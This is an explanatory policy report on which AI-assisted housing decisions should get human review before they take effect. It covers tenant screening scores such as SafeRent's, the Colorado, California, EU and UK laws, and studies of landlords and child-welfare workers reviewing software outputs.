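# Which AI-assisted housing decisions should require documented human review before they take effect

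## How an AI output becomes a housing decision

Landlords, property managers and public housing agencies use software in many decisions about who gets a home, on what terms and for how long. The software produces scores, record matches, classifications, recommendations and prices. Any of these is an AI output once someone uses it in a housing decision, whether the software uses machine learning or a few fixed rules. The housing provider is the landlord, property manager, housing authority or benefits agency that makes the decision. An adverse outcome is a decision that denies, ends or reduces a person's housing or help with housing, or gives them materially worse terms.

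Most of these decisions concern screening, eligibility, pricing or renewal. In screening, a landlord decides whether to accept an applicant, and the output is typically a score with a recommendation, such as 470 on a scale up to 800, marked "accept with conditions". Eligibility decisions determine whether a household qualifies for public help, and the output might be an automated flag that the wages an employer reported exceed the income the household declared. Pricing decisions set rents, deposits and fees, and the output is a figure, such as a suggested rent of $1,850 for a particular flat this week. In renewal, a landlord decides whether to offer a sitting tenant another lease, refuse one or begin an eviction, and might consult a predicted chance that the tenant will miss a payment next year. Vendors already sell scores that they say predict evictions, missed payments and lease renewals,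 although they market them for judging applicants.

### How widely housing providers use the tools

The most recent official survey of the field is *Rental Housing* (2025), by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress. GAO identified 34 property technology tools and examined four types: advertising platforms, tenant screening, rent-setting software and facial recognition at building entrances. It found that owners and renters "increasingly rely" on such technology but gave no percentages. GAO's interviewees included 12 technology companies and 10 of the roughly 3,300 public housing agencies, and it warns against generalising from either group.

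The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal regulator of screening companies, estimated in *Tenant Background Checks Market* (2022) that a majority of landlords use screening reports. The estimate is partly indirect. In a 2022 survey by the listings company Zillow, 68 percent of renters paid application fees, which landlords typically spend on a report. TransUnion, which sells the reports, surveyed independent landlords and put the share at nine in ten. A higher figure, "more than 90 percent", appears in *AI + Tenant Screening*, an advocacy overview by The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, but it comes from a 2017 TransUnion survey. It is therefore safe to say that most landlords use screening reports, but any more exact figure is old or comes from a seller. Neither the CFPB nor the Government Accountability Office offers a comparable figure for eligibility,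 pricing or renewal software.

Large landlords probably rely on screening tools more than small ones do. The CFPB notes that corporate owners use property management software that typically includes screening, while small independent landlords seem to prefer more discretion.

### From the data to the notice

On 27 May 2021, the property manager Metropolitan Management Group turned down Mary Louis for a flat at Granada Highlands, a complex in Malden, Massachusetts. Louis held a Housing Choice Voucher, a federal subsidy that covered about 69 percent of her rent and that a local housing authority pays directly to the landlord. Although the authority determined her eligibility for the voucher, Metropolitan decided whether to rent to her, and it relied on a score from a screening company, SafeRent Solutions. This account comes from the *Amended Complaint* (2022) that Louis and another voucher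 holder, Monica Douglas, filed in federal court. The case settled in 2024, so their account was never tested at trial.

The screening company assembles the data. According to CFPB, a standard report combines a credit file from one of the three national credit bureaus with eviction and criminal records, which screening companies often buy from data brokers rather than from the courts. Some reports add income, which the company confirms through a payroll database or the applicant's bank account. Reports usually don't show whether the applicant paid the last landlord on time, which is presumably what a landlord most wants to know, because only about 2 percent of renters have rent payments in their credit files. People seldom look at the records at this stage. Of the 17 screening companies that CFPB examined, only five advertised any manual checking, and some companies check by hand only after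 a dispute or at a landlord's request.

SafeRent's software turns such data into a number between 200 and 800. The company alone controls the formula, and it discloses the types of data used but not their weights. The complaint in Louis's case alleges that the formula counted debts unrelated to renting and ignored the voucher. Other vendors let the landlord choose both the criteria and the cutoffs through "knock-out" rules, such as rejecting applicants whose income is below three times the rent, and the software merely applies them.

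A score can lead to a rejection only after the housing provider sets a threshold. In the complaint's example, applicants scoring 500 or more are accepted, those scoring 450 to 499 are accepted with conditions (commonly a larger deposit), and those scoring 449 or less are rejected. The complaint alleges that landlords choose these cut-offs in consultation with SafeRent, without knowing how the software calculates the score. The U.S. District Court for the District of Massachusetts, in its *Order Certifying Class for Settlement Purposes* (2024), likewise described SafeRent's "decline" as based on both the score and the provider's threshold.

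Two companies therefore share responsibility for the recommendation, and each can say the other made the decision. *Digital Denials* (Wu, Nelson and Kuehnhoff, 2023), a study for the advocacy group National Consumer Law Center, reproduces a renter's complaint that this happened. The leasing agent said her company had nothing to do with the decision, and a letter from another company involved said property management made it. A federal court in Connecticut held that the housing provider decides, after a trial over a criminal-records product from the company that provides the SafeRent score. The plaintiffs appealed.

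Within the housing provider, someone in management chooses the threshold and display settings, while a leasing agent deals with the applicant. The CFPB describes a setting in the Connecticut product that hides the criminal record and shows leasing staff only a "yes" or "no". A Texas lawyer told Wu and colleagues that some landlords' staff saw only a green "go" or a red "stop" in their software. The leasing agent who answers the applicant's questions may therefore know less about the case than anyone else involved.

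Metropolitan's rejection letter told Louis that its screening service had denied her tenancy. She offered references from her landlord and her employer. According to the allegations recounted in Judge Kelley's (2023) *Memorandum and Order on Defendants' Motions to Dismiss*, Metropolitan replied that it did not accept appeals and could not override the result. An override is a reviewer's decision to depart from the AI output.

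Finally, US federal law requires a landlord who rejects someone because of a screening report to tell them so. Some vendors send this notice for the landlord, according to *Response to Tenant Screening RFI* (2023) by the Consumer Data Industry Association (CDIA), a trade body whose members include screening companies. In April 2023 Wu and colleagues surveyed 253 lawyers, advocates and housing counsellors who help renters, and 48 percent of those who answered the question said that private landlords rarely or never sent notices. The figure may well overstate the problem, because these respondents mostly meet renters who have run into trouble and because the National Consumer Law Center is co-counsel in the case against SafeRent. It still suggests that some applicants never learn that they were rejected because of a report.

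### Four degrees of automation

A person may do a great deal or nothing between the AI output and the housing decision. The software can present information, make a recommendation for a person who decides with the evidence in view, make a recommendation that stands unless someone objects, or act alone, so that the decision takes effect as soon as the output exists. The same score can be used in all four ways, as the example of an applicant with a 470 shows under the thresholds above.

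| Degree of automation | What the leasing office does with a score of 470 | What can stop a wrong result |
|---|---|---|
| Presents information | Reads the score beside the credit file, court records and references, with no recommendation on the screen | The agent's judgement of the whole file |
| Recommends | Sees "accept with conditions", opens the file and decides whether to ask for a larger deposit | The agent's override |
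| Stands unless someone objects | Asks for the larger deposit and opens the file only if the applicant complains | The applicant's complaint |
| Acts alone | Nothing: the system sends the offer with the larger deposit | A later check, if there is one |

The same product can fit different rows. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's summary of *Louis v. SafeRent Solutions, LLC*, SafeRent agreed in a settlement to stop issuing "approve" or "decline" recommendations for voucher holders for at least five years unless civil rights experts validate its scoring model. Without that validation, SafeRent gives landlords only background information about these applicants, so its service informs the decision instead of recommending one.

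Landlords can also vary how they use a score. According to the *Amended Complaint*, some change the minimum score with the number of empty units, and some take whichever applicant scores highest. These variations can decide whether an applicant with a 470 is accepted, because a landlord who refuses that score when the building is full may accept it when a third of the units are empty. The plaintiffs call the variations minor, which they were for the plaintiffs' argument, since the score governed the outcome either way. Classification should therefore be based on how an output is used in a particular decision, because a product label such as "decision support" reveals very little about that use.

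Vendors' descriptions differ on the role of human judgment. CDIA writes of a recommendation "for client review", while SafeRent's advertising, which CFPB quotes, promised landlords an end to "reliance on judgment calls by the leasing staff".

The presence of an employee does not settle which row applies either. One Massachusetts property told Louis's lawyers that its staff passed the applicant's details to the screening company, waited for a score, and sent a letter with the company's contact details if the score was too low. The staff did not know why anyone failed and saw no need to. Because they exercised no judgement at any step, the process was much closer to software acting alone than to software that recommends.

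It is uncertain how often landlords accept a score or recommendation without checking the data behind it. Among the 156 respondents who answered the question in the survey by Wu and colleagues, 46 percent said that private landlords rarely or never looked at that data. For subsidised housing, the share was about a third. A lawyer in Louisiana reported that providers there always adopted the recommendation and opened the report only when an applicant objected, but a lawyer in Minnesota reported that most landlords worked from the underlying records. Company policy explains some of the deference, and some may be due to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without weighing the other evidence.

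The clearest examples of fully automatic action are outside screening. In the buildings that GAO describes, a camera at the entrance compares a person's face with stored images, and a match lets the person in. Some rent-setting software has an auto-accept setting that applies recommended prices without a person's approval.

### Why timing matters

Even a careful review can come too late. After the refusal, Louis moved into a flat that cost more, had fewer amenities and was in an area with more crime. The court approved the settlement in December 2024, three and a half years after the refusal. The settlement set aside up to $1.175 million for payments to eligible class members, but it could not give Louis the flat at Granada Highlands.

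Landlords have little reason to hold a unit empty while an applicant disputes a screening report, especially in a tight market. Renters told CFPB (2022) that disputes over errors in these reports were long and complex and sometimes ended with no resolution. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 86 percent of respondents had seen landlords ignore a pending dispute and reject the applicant, the most common response. But one landlord who refused Monica Douglas because of a SafeRent score accepted her after she appealed with the help of a local housing advocacy group. Her appeal depended on a landlord willing to consider it and an organisation that knew how to bring it.

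Overcharges are easier to correct. If software sets a rent $60 a month too high and the landlord discovers it after ten months, the landlord can repay the $600 with interest, and the tenant has lost mainly the use of the money in the meantime. Repayment helps only people who stayed and paid. An applicant who can't raise the deposit is in effect refused, and has paid nothing that could be refunded.

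This difference leads to three kinds of review. In prior review, a person must finish checking before the decision takes effect. This is the only kind that can prevent the loss of the flat, but it delays every case, including those in which the output was right, and an applicant may lose a home because of the delay.

Review on request happens after the decision, and only if the affected person asks for it. It costs the housing provider far less, since only contested cases need review. But it misses everyone who does not know there is something to contest or has no time to contest it. The Louisiana lawyer observed that many refused applicants move on to the next property.

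A sample audit checks a random share of past decisions, which measures error without delaying individual cases. Suppose an agency makes 10,000 decisions in a year, checks 500 at random and finds 25 of them wrong. It can infer an error rate of about 5 percent, give or take two points, or roughly 500 wrong decisions across the year. But it has identified only 25 of them, and the other affected households won't hear about the errors unless the agency checks the remaining 9,500 files.

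## What the law requires, and whether review comes before or after the decision

Colorado and California each have a law whose duties begin on 1 January 2027, but neither law requires human review before a housing decision. Colorado's provides for review on request after an adverse outcome. California's lets a business choose between offering an opt-out before the decision and an appeal after it. European Union law comes closest to requiring human review beforehand, because it prohibits many decisions that software makes alone. Britain had the same prohibition but dropped most of it in 2026.

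| Law | Housing decisions it reaches | What triggers it | When a person must act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado, Senate Bill 26-189 | Leases and purchases of homes, including some prices and terms | An output that is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome | After an adverse outcome, on request, where commercially reasonable |
| California, automated decision-making rules | Provision or denial of housing by larger businesses | Software that decides without human involvement | Before, if the business offers an opt-out and the person uses it; otherwise after, on appeal |
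| EU, GDPR Article 22 | Any decision with legal or similarly significant effects | A decision that rests solely on automated processing | Before, unless an exception applies |
| UK, Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | Any decision with legal or similarly significant effects | No meaningful human involvement in the decision | After, on request, with stricter rules for sensitive data |
| EU AI Act | Public housing assistance and credit scoring | The use appears on the Act's high-risk list | Trained people oversee the system, without having to review each case |

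Federal fair housing and credit reporting law applies to American housing providers whatever their state does.

### Colorado: any output that affects the outcome

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* became law in May 2026 and replaced a broader 2024 AI law that never took effect. It regulates "consequential decisions" in seven areas, including "the lease or purchase of residential real estate in Colorado". That phrase clearly covers tenant screening. The Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), a draft from the attorney general's office, indicates that it covers lease renewals too. One of the draft's examples is a landlord who won't renew a lease because software predicts that the tenant won't pay. The Act has no exemption for small businesses, as National Law Review's *Colorado's SB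 26-189* (2026) points out, so an owner of three flats who relies on a score has the same duties as a national company.

The Act applies only if an AI output "materially influences" the decision, and this test has two parts. The housing provider must use the output as more than a trivial factor, and the output must affect the outcome, for example by scoring or ranking the applicant or by narrowing the options. Clerical and incidental uses don't count. If the leasing agent follows the recommendation to "accept with conditions" for the applicant who scored 470, and asks for a larger deposit, the output meets both parts of the test. If the agent reads the whole file and would have asked for the same deposit without the score, the output arguably had no effect, in which case the Act doesn't apply. In both cases, an outsider would see only a score of 470 followed by a larger deposit.

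The Act excludes advertising and search, so software that determines who sees a listing is exempt. It also excludes software that organises information for a person, provided the software produces no score, recommendation or other inference that influences the outcome. The exclusion for fraud prevention, which includes identity verification, could matter a good deal in housing. If software flags an applicant's payslip as forged and the landlord turns her down, the landlord could argue that this was fraud prevention and that she has no right to a review, even though a person could settle the question by phoning her employer. The exclusion ends with the words "required under state or federal law", and a court might apply those words to the whole exclusion or only to the last item in it.

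Under the Act, worse terms, including prices, count as an adverse outcome only if they are materially less favourable than those of similarly situated people and also reasonably likely to limit, delay or effectively deny access to the home. The Department does not seem to require the second condition. In one of its August examples, software sets a tenant's deposit at $2,500 when others paid between $1,500 and $2,500 for flats of the same size. The Department concludes that the landlord owes the tenant a disclosure, without considering whether the tenant could raise the money.

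The Act also applies only to technology that processes personal data to help decide something about an individual. It therefore probably doesn't cover software that suggests a rent of $1,850 for a flat based on vacancies and neighbouring rents, regardless of who applies.

### How review on request works in Colorado

A housing provider must give notice before using covered software, and a prominent public notice is enough. After an adverse outcome, the provider has 30 days to describe the decision and the software's role in it. The affected person may ask for human review and reconsideration, which the provider must offer "to the extent commercially reasonable". She may also ask for wrong data to be corrected, but the Act exempts opinions, predictions and scores from correction. An applicant can therefore have somebody else's debt removed from her data, but she has to ask for human review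 to challenge the score of 470 itself.

The housing provider bears these duties, and the company that developed the software must supply the information the reviewer needs. The Act requires a reviewer with the authority to change the decision, so a Colorado landlord could hardly tell an applicant that it has no power to override the result, as Metropolitan told Mary Louis.

This process is slower than the rental market. If a landlord refuses an applicant on 1 March, the Act allows the landlord until 31 March to explain why. If the applicant asks for a review on 31 March, the August draft would have allowed another 45 days, until 15 May. By then the landlord will almost certainly have let the flat to someone else.

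The phrase "commercially reasonable" could also weaken the right considerably. According to National Law Review (2026), the adopted rules require a company that declines a review as commercially unreasonable to support its decision with specific evidence. The August draft presumed that review was commercially reasonable when the harm was a severe and irreversible denial of a basic human need, and it applied that presumption to the tenant whose landlord refused to renew the lease.

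### From the August draft to the adopted rules

The Department published its first draft of the rules on 11 August 2026 and a revised draft on 6 October, and adopted the rules on 19 November. According to Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026), the rules still need a formal opinion from the attorney general and have to be published, and they become final 20 days after that.

The August draft addressed the case of an agent who might have reached the same decision anyway. The Department proposed two alternative standards for material influence and asked the public to choose between them. Both contained the same presumption, which Mondaq's *Colorado Releases Proposed Rules For Its AI And Chatbot Safety Laws* (2026) describes. The Department would presume material influence, unless the company proved otherwise, when three conditions were met. The output had to limit the options,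 set a threshold or provide something like a score about the individual. The decision-maker had to have looked at the output, or the software had to have used it to filter what the decision-maker saw. And the outcome had to be consistent with the output. A landlord whose agent saw the 470 and asked for a larger deposit would have had to show that the agent reached that result independently.

The October draft kept a presumption, since the US Chamber of Commerce was still asking the Department to narrow it later that month. The law firm Barnes & Thornburg's *Colorado's New AI Hiring Law Creates Significant Compliance Considerations For Employers* (2026) summarizes the adopted rules. Under that summary, an output may materially influence a decision if the decision-maker reviews it, if the company uses it to filter or narrow the information considered, or if it settles the decision without meaningful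 human involvement. The summary doesn't require the output and the outcome to agree, which would make the adopted test wider than the August presumption. It also doesn't mention a presumption or how a company could rebut one. Because the summary is a paraphrase written for employers, a landlord whose case depends on these differences should consult the rule itself.

The other August provision that bears on timing was a stay, a temporary halt to the adverse outcome. The draft required one "where possible" while the housing provider corrected wrong data and while a person reviewed the decision. For a tenant facing non-renewal, this would have come close to prior review, because once she asked for a review, her lease would have continued until the reviewer finished. It would have helped an applicant much less, because suspending a refusal doesn't give her the flat. The draft did not define "where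 possible" or say whether the landlord had to keep the flat empty during the stay.

The Act contains no stay, so the provision depended entirely on the Department's power to clarify and implement the statute. National Law Review's summary of the adopted rules lists the rights to correction and review but does not mention a stay. Tenants and landlords should check the adopted text before assuming that the Department kept or dropped it.

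### Whether the Colorado Act covers housing authorities

In its cover letter to the October draft, the Department said that the Act does not apply to state and local governments, but encouraged them to comply voluntarily when they provide essential services, according to Mondaq's *Colorado’s Interim Draft ADMT Rules* (2026). If the Department is right, then in a case like Louis's, the housing authority that decides whether she qualifies for a voucher would owe her nothing under the Act, while the landlord who turns down her application would owe her a disclosure and the chance of a review.

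The statute partly supports this reading, because it places its duties on a "person doing business in Colorado", and an authority that issues vouchers isn't obviously doing business. But the covered areas also include "essential government services and public benefits, including eligibility and renewal determinations". If every public body is exempt, that item applies only to the private companies and non-profits that help to run public programmes, which seems too narrow for such broad wording. It is even harder to treat authorities that let their own flats as exempt, because they do much the same thing as a private landlord. The question remains open because a cover letter doesn't bind a court, although the attorney general is unlikely to bring a case that contradicts his own office's reading.

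### The xAI lawsuit and the enforcement freeze

For now the attorney general cannot enforce the Act against anyone. xAI, which makes the Grok chatbot, sued him in federal court over the earlier AI law. On 27 April 2026 the court granted a joint motion to suspend enforcement, according to National Law Review, and the suspension carried over to the Act when it replaced that law.

Under the current terms, as Moore & Van Allen describes them, xAI has 28 days from the adoption of the rules to ask for an injunction, which puts the deadline at about 17 December. The attorney general may not enforce the Act until 14 days after the court rules on that motion, so enforcement could begin when the Act takes effect on 1 January only if the court ruled by 18 December. xAI may also decide not to file. The freeze restricts the attorney general but does not change the Act's starting date.

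Only the attorney general can enforce these rights, and the Act creates no new right for tenants or applicants to sue. Until the freeze ends, an applicant who asks for a review will get one only if the landlord chooses to comply.

Even afterwards, enforcement will probably be limited. Fines can reach $20,000 per violation, but until 2030 the attorney general must first give a company 60 days to fix a violation, if he considers that possible and the company has not acted knowingly or repeatedly. The legislature gave the Department $46,190 for this work in fiscal year 2026–27, assuming it would need less than half of one additional full-time post.

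### What business groups object to

Business groups mainly object to the timetable. Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window* reports that at the hearing on 26 October, representatives of technology companies, banks and other industries pressed the attorney general on the short time for compliance and on possible conflicts with existing laws. In September, AFSA (2026), a trade association for lenders and other financial services companies, had already written that its members needed considerably more time even under the most efficient plan, and that several of the proposed rules exceeded the Department's authority.

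The complaint that companies had too little time to prepare is strong. On the *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking* page, the Colorado Attorney General promised a revised draft by 23 September, but the Department issued it two weeks late. Companies then had 43 days between the adoption of the rules and the start of the Act. The Department said it would concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adapted. Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, objected on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce that this statement is not binding and leaves the key words undefined. He asked for at least twelve months after publication, a grace period or staged dates. The freeze has since given companies some of this time but no certainty.

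Crenshaw also criticised the Department, fairly, for publishing no quantitative analysis of what the rules would cost. In housing, the cost of review on request depends mostly on how many people ask. If a landlord refuses 400 applicants a year, 20 of them request a review and each review takes two hours, the landlord needs 40 hours of staff time, compared with 800 hours if a person had to review every refusal in advance. A stay could cost more than the review itself, because keeping a flat empty for 45 days at $1,850 a month loses the landlord nearly $2,800 in rent. It isn't surprising, then, that the August draft softened the duty with "where possible".

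Crenshaw suggested that if the Department phased in the obligations, it should start with those that have the highest impact, and he named one, meaningful human review.

### California: only software that replaces a person

California's rules fall under the California Consumer Privacy Act, the state's general privacy law. They took effect on 1 January 2026, but businesses that already use automated technology for significant decisions have until 1 January 2027 to comply with the requirements for those decisions, according to National Law Review's *California’s ADMT Regulations Reshape the AI Business Landscape* (2025). *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026), written for IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, compares them with Colorado's. Both states' rules cover housing, but California's apply to far fewer housing decisions.

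Many landlords are too small to fall under the rules, which apply to businesses that have annual revenue above roughly $28 million, handle the personal information of at least 100,000 consumers or households a year, or earn more than half their revenue from selling or sharing such information. A landlord who charges $1,850 a month per flat would need about 1,260 flats to reach the revenue threshold. Public housing authorities are also exempt because the privacy law regulates only for-profit businesses.

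The rules also cover only the "provision or denial" of housing. A refusal clearly qualifies, and a non-renewal probably does. It is doubtful whether requiring a larger deposit qualifies, unless it amounts to a refusal. Colorado's law, by contrast, expressly addresses differences in price.

The most important limit is that the technology must replace or "substantially replace" human decision-making, which means that the business uses the output to decide without human involvement. To count as human involvement, a person must know how to interpret the output, analyse it together with any other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. The staff at the Massachusetts property merely passed on the result, which would fail this test, so in California the property's software would be covered if the owner was large enough. If a leasing agent instead opened the file and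 decided with the score in view, that would pass the test and the same software would be exempt.

A covered business must tell people about the software before or when it collects the information it plans to process. It can then let them opt out. If an applicant opts out, the business must decide another way, and a person must be involved before the decision takes effect, because the applicant has declined a decision made by software alone. But the business may instead offer an appeal to a human reviewer who can overturn the decision, and a landlord with a flat to fill has good reason to prefer that. California therefore requires human review before the decision takes effect only when the landlord offers the opt-out and the applicant uses it.

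### Europe and Britain

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The GDPR has no special rule for housing, but refusing someone a home or ending a housing benefit almost certainly has such effects. The Court of Justice of the European Union reads the article as a prohibition, so a housing provider can break it even if nobody objects.

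The exceptions are automated decisions that are necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention, and a law that authorises automated decisions must provide suitable safeguards. A landlord would struggle to show that rejecting people by software alone is necessary, because landlords have long chosen tenants without it. In most cases, a person therefore has to take part before the decision takes effect. Where an exception applies, review on request can be enough.

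In its judgment of 7 December 2023 on SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit bureau, the court extended the prohibition to companies that produce scores. A lender had refused a woman a loan based on information from SCHUFA. When she asked the bureau about her data, it gave her the score and a general explanation of the method but kept the weights secret. SCHUFA argued that the lender had made the decision. The court held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. Otherwise the bureau could say that it only calculated the score, and the lender would be unable to explain how it was calculated.

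SafeRent and Metropolitan divided their work in much the same way. The reasoning in the credit case should also apply to a European landlord who rejects every applicant who scores below a cut-off, because a tenancy is a contract. The company that sold the score would then fall directly under the prohibition, whereas Colorado makes the landlord responsible for the review.

Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 from February 2026. British landlords and councils may now leave significant decisions entirely to software if they inform the person affected, let them make representations and contest the decision, and provide human intervention on request. The stricter approach still applies to decisions that use especially sensitive data, such as data on health or ethnic origin. A council that gives some social housing applicants priority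 on medical grounds uses health data, so it would generally still need to involve a person in the decision or have a specific legal basis for not doing so.

The EU AI Act regulates systems more than individual decisions. Its list of high-risk uses includes software that public authorities use to assess eligibility for essential benefits and services, including housing assistance, according to the preamble. The list also includes software that evaluates people's creditworthiness. It doesn't name private tenant screening, so a screening product is on the list only to the extent that it assesses credit. Organisations that use a high-risk system must assign its oversight to competent, trained people, but these people don't have to review each housing decision before it takes effect. The duties were due to begin in August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses,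 as the National Law Review reported in July 2026.

### Whether the laws reward token involvement

A law that applies only when software decides alone seems easy for companies to avoid by having an employee look at the software's output. California's rules have this limit, so once a person is sufficiently involved in the decision, the landlord doesn't have to offer an opt-out or an appeal, or even give notice.

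A commentary on the legal news site Mondaq argues that businesses can't escape California's rules through nominal human review if algorithms drive the decision. The three-part test supports this, since an agent who sees only a green "go" or a red "stop" has no other information to analyse. But violations would be hard to detect, because the business judges for itself whether its staff meet the test and sends no notice under these rules if it decides that they do. Applicants then have little reason to suspect that software decided their case, so few will complain. In practice, a business whose staff only appear to be involved may avoid the rules almost as easily as one whose staff really are.

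Article 22 of the GDPR covers decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so it also tempts companies to add a token human reviewer to avoid the rule. European data protection authorities said in their 2018 guidelines that oversight must be more than a token gesture, and Britain has now written "meaningful" into the statute. The SCHUFA judgment also partly closes this loophole. If an employee nearly always follows the score, the landlord is drawing strongly on it, and the employee's involvement doesn't exempt the company that produced the score.

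In Colorado, human review mostly does not take a decision outside the law. Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *Colorado's Updated AI Law* (2026) describes the Act as having no categorical exception for human review. Even if a human agent reads every score and makes every final decision, the Act still applies as long as the scores make a difference to the outcome. A surer way to avoid the Act is to remove the score and the recommendation altogether, much as SafeRent agreed to do for voucher holders. The landlord then has to make the judgement that the software used to make.

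Colorado has the opposite problem, because it gives landlords little credit for careful prior review. A landlord whose staff check every proposed refusal against the court records owes the same notices, and the same review on request, as one whose software sends refusals automatically. The August presumption would have changed this slightly, because landlords could have rebutted it with evidence of independent judgement. Without the presumption, the careful landlord pays for both reviews, and the cheapest way to comply is to let the software refuse applicants and review only the refusals where someone asks.

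## Whether human reviewers catch machine errors

The laws in Colorado, California and Europe all rely on human reviewers to recognize when an AI output is wrong. Evidence from real decisions suggests that reviewers catch some errors and miss many others. At a child-welfare hotline in Pennsylvania, workers overrode about a third of the software's most urgent warnings overall and 43 percent of those that were mistaken. The studies of landlords measure how much a score sways them, but not the catch rate, which is the share of wrong AI outputs that reviewers correct.

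### How a displayed score changes landlords' decisions

*Which Information Matters?* (So, 2022) describes an experiment with 209 people who said they were landlords, recruited through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. Each read 25 invented screening reports and accepted the applicant, accepted with an added deposit of up to three months' rent, or refused. Five reports were clean. Ten contained a minor or unresolved record, such as a dismissed eviction case, and ten contained a serious one, such as an eviction order or a felony conviction. All applicants had "fair" credit, and no report named the applicant.

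The landlords saw the reports in one of three formats. The table gives the share of applicants they accepted, with or without a deposit, calculated from the odds in So's regression.

| What the landlord saw | Clean report | Minor or unresolved record | Serious record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only that a record existed (65 landlords) | 92% | 74% | 73% |
| A low, mid or high risk score, with the details behind a link (73 landlords) | 95% | 62% | 39% |
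| The details, with no score (71 landlords) | 95% | 72% | 60% |

Landlords who could read that a judge had dismissed the case accepted applicants with minor records about as often as landlords who knew only that some record existed. When the screen showed a "mid" score, acceptance fell to 62 percent. In So's interpretation, this is automation bias, specifically a commission error, in which a person acts on an output despite evidence against it. The other form is an omission error, in which a person misses a problem because the software raised no alarm.

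Landlords had particular trouble with eviction records. Among those who saw the details without a score, 74 percent accepted applicants whose record showed no eviction order, and 68 percent accepted applicants with one. Whether a record shows an order matters to tenants because landlords often file for eviction to collect rent and then drop the case. A study of Washington, DC, cited by So, found that only 5.5 percent of eviction filings in 2018 ended with the tenant's removal. About half of the landlords who explained their approach said they treated all eviction records alike. These landlords were applying a fixed rule of their own, so removing the software would not have corrected their mistake.

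The experiment can't show whether landlords catch machine errors, because its scores were never wrong. It gave minor records a "mid" score and serious ones a "high" score. For eviction records, the score seems to have helped landlords distinguish minor from serious cases. When they saw a score, they accepted 65 percent of applicants without an eviction order and 42 percent of those with one, a much wider gap than when they saw only the details. But they also accepted fewer people in both groups.

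In the experiment, So compared each of the fuller formats with the bare record but reported no direct test of the score against the details, so chance may explain part of the difference between 62 and 72 percent. The experiment also can't confirm So's plausible prediction that large landlords will show more automation bias because they need a standardised process, since 87 percent of the participants managed ten units or fewer.

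Displaying the score also raised deposits. Landlords who accepted an applicant with a record usually wanted a larger deposit than from one with a clean report. A "mid" score widened that difference by 0.35 of a month's rent and a "high" score by 0.40, or about $650 and $740 for a flat at $1,850 a month.

### Whether 37 percent of landlords rely solely on the recommendation

The most direct survey of landlords is *Screened Out of Housing* (2024), by the California advocacy group TechEquity with Wonyoung So. A market research firm surveyed 407 California landlords in January and February 2024. People sometimes report the survey's main result as showing that 37 percent of landlords rely solely on the screening recommendation.

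The questionnaire doesn't support the word "solely". When landlords were asked how they used scores or recommendations in their final decision, 37 percent chose "Follow the recommendation/score", and 60 percent said they reviewed the score or recommendation individually against the tenant's other characteristics. A landlord who reads the whole file and nearly always agrees with the software could honestly have chosen either answer.

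In the same survey, TechEquity reports that 38 percent of landlords receive either a score or a recommendation without the underlying reports. The figure rises to about 40 percent when it includes landlords who receive both but no reports. These landlords can still phone an employer or a previous landlord, but they can't notice that an eviction record belongs to somebody else because they never see the record.

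Even the 60 percent who review individually may do little reviewing. About 58 percent of landlords said they automatically deny applicants who fail their eviction criteria, so some landlords probably gave both answers. This fits the fixed rules that landlords described in So's experiment.

TechEquity also concludes, on weak evidence, that small landlords depend more on recommendations than landlords overall. Landlords with one to four units made up 57 percent of the sample and 62 percent of those who follow the recommendation. Only about 150 landlords follow it, so a difference of that size could easily be due to chance. Rosen and colleagues, whom So cites, found in interviews that large landlords rely more on algorithms and strict rules.

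Landlords look more careful in a survey by RentRedi, a company that sells them software. In its *Background Checks Are Top Priority for Landlords*, 91 percent said they verify employment and 90 percent said they confirm income. More than 60 percent said they check both, along with references, credit scores and rental history. Multifamily Executive's *Background Checks Are Top Tier for Tenant Screening* gives the number polled as 700. Both surveys can be right, since a landlord may confirm an applicant's income and then follow the score. But both rely on landlords describing their own diligence. The renters' lawyers and counsellors whom Wu and colleagues surveyed gave a harsher account. TechEquity reports that 54 percent of them said private landlords rarely consider extenuating circumstances and 24 percent said they never do.

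### Child-welfare workers who saw wrong scores

To measure how often reviewers catch machine errors, researchers need real decisions in which the software was wrong and someone later worked out the right answer. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) examines such decisions, which arose from a technical fault. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, hotline workers decide whether a call about possible child abuse or neglect needs an investigation. From August 2016, software showed them a risk score from 1 to 20, calculated from county records. If the score for a child's risk of being removed from home was 18 or more, the screen marked the call as a "mandatory screen-in", and the worker needed a supervisor's approval to decide against an investigation.

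The fault fed wrong values into the software, often a zero in place of the value in the records. The researchers recalculated the scores and compared them with the ones workers had seen. Their data covered 11,802 calls from before and after the launch.

Workers did well when the score was too low. Among calls with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated nearly 60 percent of those whose true score was higher and around 30 percent of the rest. The higher rate was justified, because investigators then opened a case in more than half of the underestimated calls they looked into, compared with 15 percent of the others in that range.

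Workers did less well when the score was too high. They did not investigate 43 percent of the calls that the software had marked mandatory by mistake, but they also did not investigate 34 percent of all calls marked mandatory. The 43 percent therefore overstates how well they recognised errors, since they would have overridden many of these warnings anyway. The gap between mistaken and correct warnings is somewhat larger than nine points, because the 34 percent includes the mistaken ones. Below the highest band of scores, the researchers found no clear sign that workers noticed overestimates.

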